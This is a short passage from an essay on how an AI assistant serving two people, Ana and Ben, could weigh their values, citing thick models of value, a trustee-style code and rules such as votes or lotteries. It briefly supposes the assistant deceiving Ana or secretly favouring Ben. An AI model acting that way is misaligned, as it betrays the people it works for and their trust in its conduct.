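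There is little evidence about how well this would work. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Norms also leave some decisions open. A trustee's code can stop the assistant from deceiving Ana or secretly favouring Ben, but the assistant still has to choose between the clinic and the park after consulting them both. Ana and Ben could agree in advance to settle that by a vote, a lottery or a weighted sum, but each of those rules has the drawbacks described earlier.
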